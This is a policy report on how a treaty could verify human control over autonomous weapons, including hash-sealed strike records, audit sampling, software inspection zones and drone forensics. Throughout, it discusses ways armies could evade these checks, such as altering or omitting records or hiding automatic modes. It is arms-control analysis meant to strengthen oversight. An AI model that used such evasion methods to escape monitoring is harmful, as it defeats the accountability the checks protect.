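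Limits on area and duration have the advantage of being partly physical. The largest area a drone can search is roughly its speed multiplied by its flying time and the width of the strip its sensor covers. At 100 km/h with a strip half a kilometre wide, a drone with a half-hour battery can search at most 25 km², whatever its software. With nine hours of fuel, about the endurance of the Israeli Harpy, the limit would be 450 km². An inspector can measure a battery or fuel tank, and fitting a larger one takes more work than installing new software.

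This works only for short-range weapons. A large drone may need to fly for a day under remote control, so a treaty that allowed such flights could not limit its fuel. Software would have to keep its autonomous searches within set boundaries, and an inspector cannot rely on software limits. Physical limits also do not show where an army will use the weapon. A search of 25 km² could cover empty desert or a large part of a city. The elements text sets no maximum area or duration, so inspectors would have no figure to compare with their measurements.

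The ICRC's proposal to allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, would be easier to check afterwards. If the wreck is a bus, a journalist with a camera can show that an autonomous strike on it would have broken the rule, without anyone having to reconstruct what the commander knew about the passengers.

The accused government could still reply that a person had aimed the drone, in which case the restriction would not apply. It could use the same defence against a ban on targeting people or limits on area and duration, because these rules also cover only autonomous attacks. Such rules would leave fewer facts in dispute, but the government could escape them by denying that the attack was autonomous, unless the treaty also required it to keep evidence of who controlled each strike.

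## Methods proposed for checking human control

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a set of checks to confirm after each attack that a human had controlled it, because no inspector can establish that a drone's software lacks an autonomous option. A government accused of an autonomous attack could clear itself by producing a reliable record of the person who ordered it. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, explained that states could still ban autonomous weapons outright but should enforce the ban by asking for proof of human control.

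Their treaty would be stricter than the elements text because it would require a human decision for every use of force. A new international body would register all remotely operated weapons and inspect them periodically. National laws would punish violations and oblige soldiers to report them. Automatic defences against incoming missiles and shells would be allowed only under supervision, and they could not fire while a person still had time to decide.

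### A record that nobody can secretly alter

The proposal depends on a hash, a short string of characters that a mathematical function computes from a file. In CSET's example, one common function reduces the nearly 40,000 words of the Book of Genesis to 64 characters. The same text always produces the same hash, but changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the text from the hash or write a different text that produces the same hash.

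Suppose an operator watching a drone's video feed sees what looks like a rocket launcher on a lorry and orders a strike at 14:03:10. The control station saves the video the operator saw, the commands, a camera view of the operator's hands and screen, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. A sealed device at the station then computes a hash of this record and stores the hash with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design is public, unlike that of a black box.

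The drone carries a glass box too. It detects the missile launch at 14:03:16 and stores that time with a hash of the drone's own data. Immediately after the strike, the station sends its hash over the radio link, and the drone's box also stores this hash. The army keeps both full records. The treaty body collects only the hashes and times, during inspections or through a secure connection.

Eight months later, villagers complain that the lorry was carrying furniture. The treaty body asks for the record, computes its hash and compares it with the one it holds. If the army has cut two seconds from the video, the hashes won't match. The order must also come before the launch, and the station's hash in the drone's box is evidence that the station and the drone were in contact. Altmann suggests waiting months before asking, so that the footage no longer helps the enemy, but not much more than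 a year.

A drone that explodes on impact can't bring its recorder back. Altmann proposes that it send its data to the control station before the attack, and that the station compute both hashes. This removes much of the benefit of having two recorders, since someone at the station could then forge both records. Jamming could also stop the data from arriving.

The times stored with the hashes in the treaty body's database would show anyone who stole it when an army was striking and how often. Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief would get "only strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the hashes themselves. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) warns of a similar leak in the monitoring of AI training, where harmless-looking compliance data could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments. An army could hide the number of strikes by depositing one combined hash a day, but it would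 then have up to a day to tamper with the records, and auditors would not know how many records to expect.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the record since the box sealed it, but not that the record was true to begin with. An army could feed the station false video, or let a program choose the target and send the order as if somebody had pressed the button. *A-Tag* (2026) addresses the same weakness in digital signatures, which malware or an automated process can produce with nobody present. Its system signs a file only after checking that a live person is there. A similar check on a weapon would detect that the operator was missing, but not that an operator had approved the strike without looking at the screen.

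Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command. To make careless approval harder, they suggest that operators might have to take one unmistakable action to select a target and another to start the attack. Many records could also reveal habits that a single record would not. If an operator approved 400 proposals in a row after two seconds each, it would be reasonable to suspect automation bias. But commanders who expected an audit could tell operators to wait 30 seconds before pressing the button.

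Unrecorded strikes are the most serious problem. An army could disconnect a glass box or keep a second fleet that it never registered. International nuclear inspectors once had a similar problem. According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), early safeguards concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although other countries discovered the weapons programmes, or the states running them abandoned them, before they produced a bomb. With autonomous weapons, there is less time for a lucky discovery because an army can install new software in days.

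Outsiders could sometimes notice a missing record. If reporters find fresh drone wreckage and the treaty body has no hash for that morning, the army would need to explain why. Gubrud suggested that records might be tied to places as well as times, which would make this comparison easier. But if both sides in a war fly similar drones, a missing hash could mean either that the army hid a strike or that the enemy carried it out.

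A detailed log does not by itself show that a human was in control. *Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (2024) proposes a tamper-proof recorder for a drone that is meant to attack on its own. The recorder would store every sensor reading and the drone's response to it. Investigators could use these records to reconstruct the flight and still find no human order to strike.

The elements text accepts indirect control. A munition that searches an area without a radio link receives no order at the moment of the strike. Its record would have to show the area, duration and target profile the commander set before launch, and what was known about civilians there. Investigators could compare these settings with the place where the munition struck. If it hit something inside the area, they would still have to judge whether the commander knew enough. The munition would also probably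 have destroyed its own data. Checking records therefore works much better for a rule that requires a person to approve each strike than for the standard that states adopted.

### How many strikes to audit

Besides investigating complaints, the treaty body could check some strikes at random, as Gubrud suggested. If 5 per cent of an army's strikes break the rule, the chance that 20 randomly chosen records are all clean is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so an audit of 20 has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one breach. These figures hold if the list of strikes is long, complete and accurate, and auditors recognise every breach they see.

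| Strikes that break the rule | Chance that 20 records include a breach | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 14 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

Records may be dishonest, and auditors may not recognise every breach. If auditors recognise only half of the breaches, perhaps because a hasty approval looks much like a careful one, the chance of finding at least one breach in a sample of 20 records falls from 64 to 40 per cent, and they need 119 records instead of 59.

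An incomplete list weakens an audit more. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes, 50 of which break the rule, and leaves 40 of those 50 off the list. Only 10 of the remaining 960 entries are breaches, so an audit of 20 has about a 19 per cent chance of finding one. If the army omits all 50, even an audit of the whole list will find no breaches.

An audit that finds no violations can also have missed many. An army that broke the rule in 400 of 10,000 strikes would have about a 9 per cent chance of passing an audit of 59 strikes. Auditors can improve their chance of finding a violation by concentrating on suspicious strikes. If a fifth of those broke the rule, 14 records would be enough for a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

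Every record an army hands over shows what its sensors can see and how its operators choose targets, so a larger audit exposes more secrets. Governments can't calculate how large an audit should be, so they have to make a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. Daley recalls that they made such judgements in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed that year didn't cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

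### Weapons reviews and test results

Strike records provide little evidence of whether a weapon was fit for use. A weapons review should establish that before an army fields the weapon, and the state could share the results. A useful summary would list the permitted target profiles, the settings a commander can limit, the test conditions and the error rates. Other states could then see whether the reviewers had asked the right questions, and investigators could compare later strikes with the stated limits.

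The state that wants the weapon also reviews it, so it can choose tests that make the weapon look good, such as a trial in an empty desert. At the expert group's last session, Australia supported restoring the word "realistic" to the paragraph on simulations, because realistic simulations give users more confidence in a system. With that word restored, a reviewer could more easily object to the desert trial, but an outsider could object only after seeing how the state ran the test.

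Detailed results are also useful to an enemy. If a report showed that a munition often mistakes a tank under wet netting for a haystack, an enemy would learn how to hide its tanks. States could publish the test method and the overall error rate but keep the list of failures secret, though other states would then have somewhat less confidence in the results.

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS encouraged only a voluntary exchange of "relevant practices" in legal reviews, and allowed for national security and commercial secrets. A state could therefore explain its review procedure without disclosing any results. In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the expert group that the draft's section on reviews should become the basis for binding rules. Such rules would make the reviews harder to skip but would not by themselves make them public.

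National auditors could also use purchasing documents to check human control. SIPRI researchers have examined military procurement. According to UNODA, this is the stage at which states carry out legal reviews and specify how people will interact with a weapon. If a contract requires that a drone can't fire without an operator's command, an auditor can ask for the tests that confirmed it, without having to share the weapon's design with another country. The check depends on the auditor's independence, and soldiers may later use the drone in ways the contract did not cover.

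### Inspecting control stations and software

Visitors to a control station could see how many drones each operator controls, whether the screen shows original images or only a computer's conclusions, and whether there is a working abort command. Gubrud and Altmann want operators to have positive control over target selection, and commanders to have enough information without relying on the machine's assessment. They also suggest that a treaty might ban control through brain-computer interfaces, where a "decision" could be little more than a thought.

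An inspection like this can show that human control is possible, but not that operators exercise it in battle. An army could also hide an automatic mode from the menu or use a different station in wartime. The displays would reveal the quality of a state's sensors and how its units share information, so the state might prefer to demonstrate the controls with simulated images.

CSET's Matthew Mittelsteadt proposed a way to inspect part of a weapon's software and leave the rest secret. Engineers would divide the system into open "verification zones" and sealed "quarantine zones". The weapon-release system would be open, while fuel management could stay sealed. Inspectors would assume that any sealed part might contain AI and trace where the release system gets its instructions. If a command to fire could come from a sealed part, the weapon would fail inspection. A small piece of software could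 act as a checkpoint, letting a sealed navigation system pass on coordinates but accepting the command to fire only from a source under human control.

The idea suits a drone that drops bombs, but it has gaps. A radio command that reaches the drone may come from a computer on the ground, so inspectors would need to check the control station too. A loitering munition attacks by flying into the target, so it has no separate act of release and its navigation software is part of the weapon. Sealing off that software would hide what inspectors need to see. Mittelsteadt also expects that armies would have to redesign many systems whose parts are now closely connected, and that opening even part of the software would increase the risk of hacking.

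Even full access to a machine-learning system might not show how it will behave. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that methods for interpreting neural networks, the systems behind most modern image recognition, do not yet produce conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept. It is easier to check whether such a network can send a command to fire than to predict its output.

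Since an army can change its software after an inspection, inspectors could store a hash of the approved version and compare it with a hash of the software on the drone at their next visit. This would detect a change without exposing the code, but it would not show whether the change was a harmless repair or a new automatic mode. It would also miss any change if the army restored the approved version before each visit.

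Continuous monitoring could narrow that gap. Mittelsteadt suggests fitting a sensor that learns the electromagnetic emissions produced when the approved software runs and raises an alarm when the pattern changes. In research funded by the US military, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. But ageing circuits, power lines and radar jammers also affect emissions, so a battlefield could set off many false alarms.

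Secure chips are another option. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers whether they could verify how a drone makes its decisions. It concludes that if the chips only verify, a state could stop the monitoring and break its commitments at any time. But other states would notice that the reports had stopped, which might serve as a warning if they had time to act.

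### What can be seen from outside

CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) suggests limiting physical features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as a weapon's size, endurance or payload, instead of its software. States worried about swarms of small drones that attack people could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Cold War treaties took a similar approach when they banned whole classes of missile instead of only those with nuclear warheads. Checking compliance would expose few secrets because the features are already visible. But a ban on small armed drones would also cover those under full human control, and Russia and Ukraine have built and fielded more than a million drones.

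Gubrud reasons that an armed vehicle with neither a cockpit nor a data link to an operator is probably meant to act autonomously, though a vehicle with a link may also be meant to do so. A missing link is not conclusive either, because a drone sent to fixed coordinates may lack one even though a person chose its target. Such a drone is closer to a cruise missile than to an autonomous weapon.

The number of munitions per operator can be more revealing. Suppose 200 drones hit 200 moving vehicles within a minute, and an operator needs 20 seconds to pick out a vehicle and order a strike. Each operator could direct three strikes in that minute, so the attack would need at least 67 operators. If the unit has only ten control stations, people could have directed at most 30 of the strikes in this way. The army might reply that other units had helped, and an outsider would have to know about those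 units to judge the claim. The calculation also doesn't work for strikes on buildings, because planners could have assigned each drone its target the day before.

Kallenborn also suggests looking at speed and adaptability. A drone that turns towards a vehicle a tenth of a second after the vehicle emerges from behind a barn has reacted faster than a remote operator could. An army could hide this by programming a two-second delay, but would lose some of the speed that made autonomy attractive. Observers would also need sensors close enough to measure the reaction, and publishing the measurements could reveal the sensors' locations.

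### Investigation after an incident

Armies that use many drones also lose many, which gives investigators a chance to examine them. Kallenborn lists flight logs, images and video among the data they might recover. A drone with no means of receiving commands was probably operating on its own. Kallenborn also considers the lack of a specialised AI chip strong evidence that a drone was not capable of autonomy. That seems too strong, because Mittelsteadt notes that ordinary processors may be enough for autonomy in small drones.

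The most useful evidence would be a command log combined with video. If the operator's last command came 40 seconds before the target first appeared on camera, the operator could not have picked it out from that drone's images. Someone might still have identified it through another sensor, so investigators would also need the control station's record. If glass boxes were in use, investigators could compare the hashes on the wreck with those in the treaty body's database, and a hash the army had never reported would suggest a hidden strike.

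Whoever captures a drone usually has an interest in what its examination shows. An enemy could delete a command from the log or publish only the damaging part of a video, so a neutral laboratory would need custody of the drone as early as possible. Intercepted radio messages might show that a commander ordered an autonomous attack, but publishing them could reveal how a state listens to its rivals.

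The December draft would have required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting possible violations. Military investigators can question the operator and read secret logs, so they are better placed than outsiders to establish what happened. But they belong to the organisation under suspicion, and the draft did not require them to share their findings with other states.

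### Doctrine and training rules

An army that regularly uses a weapon covers it in its manuals and courses. States could exchange their rules on who may switch on an automatic mode, where they may use it and what training they need first. Kallenborn argues that such documents help outsiders judge whether an accusation is plausible. For example, a course that teaches crews to launch munitions that hunt vehicles without a data link would undermine a government's claim that its forces never do so. The absence of such a course proves much less, because an army could keep a secret annex or train a small unit separately.

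Detailed rules might help an enemy, although general ones reveal little. An enemy who read in a manual that crews must not use automatic mode within two kilometres of a hospital would know where to put its vehicles. States could tell each other which types of limits they use and disclose the distances only in confidential inspections.

UNIDIR has done some preparatory work on this kind of exchange. During the expert group's last session, it held four workshops in which delegates could apply the laws of war to realistic scenarios. UNIDIR (2026) also discussed confidence-building measures with a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing that takes part in unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. Such meetings can show where governments interpret a rule differently, but not how their armies behave.

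### What states have tried or accepted

States have accepted several of these methods for other weapons. The Vienna Document, an agreement among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, provides for observation of military exercises and exchanges of photographs and technical data on tanks and other major weapons. Altmann proposes extending these exchanges to remotely operated weapons and including the weapons' size. This would help inspectors recognise the weapons but would not show how they choose targets.

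Armed forces also routinely record their remotely controlled attacks, according to Altmann, so the hash method would add little to their costs. But no government appears to have tried depositing hashes of those records with an outside body. Altmann wrote in 2024 that engineers still had to develop and test the scheme, and that ways of cheating needed systematic study. He points to projects such as the UK-Norway Initiative as a model for joint tests. In that project, the two countries practised verifying the dismantling of a nuclear warhead without revealing its design.

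States could begin without a treaty. Altmann suggests that, as a confidence-building measure, a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and confirm on request that a recording is authentic. A government that expected false accusations would have a reason to join, since it could prove that its footage was not edited later. But participating governments would choose which strikes to record, so the scheme could support a denial about one strike without showing that the army followed the rule in others.

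On 4 September 2026, hours before the expert group adopted the elements text, Türkiye said that nothing in the report should be read as requiring states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to a United Nations transcript. It also said that each state should conduct weapons reviews according to its own obligations. This position would rule out any reading of the text that obliges Türkiye to open its targeting software to inspectors. The hash method conflicts less with this position because it requires neither source code nor training data, but Türkiye could still object that the video and commands in a strike record expose proprietary technology.
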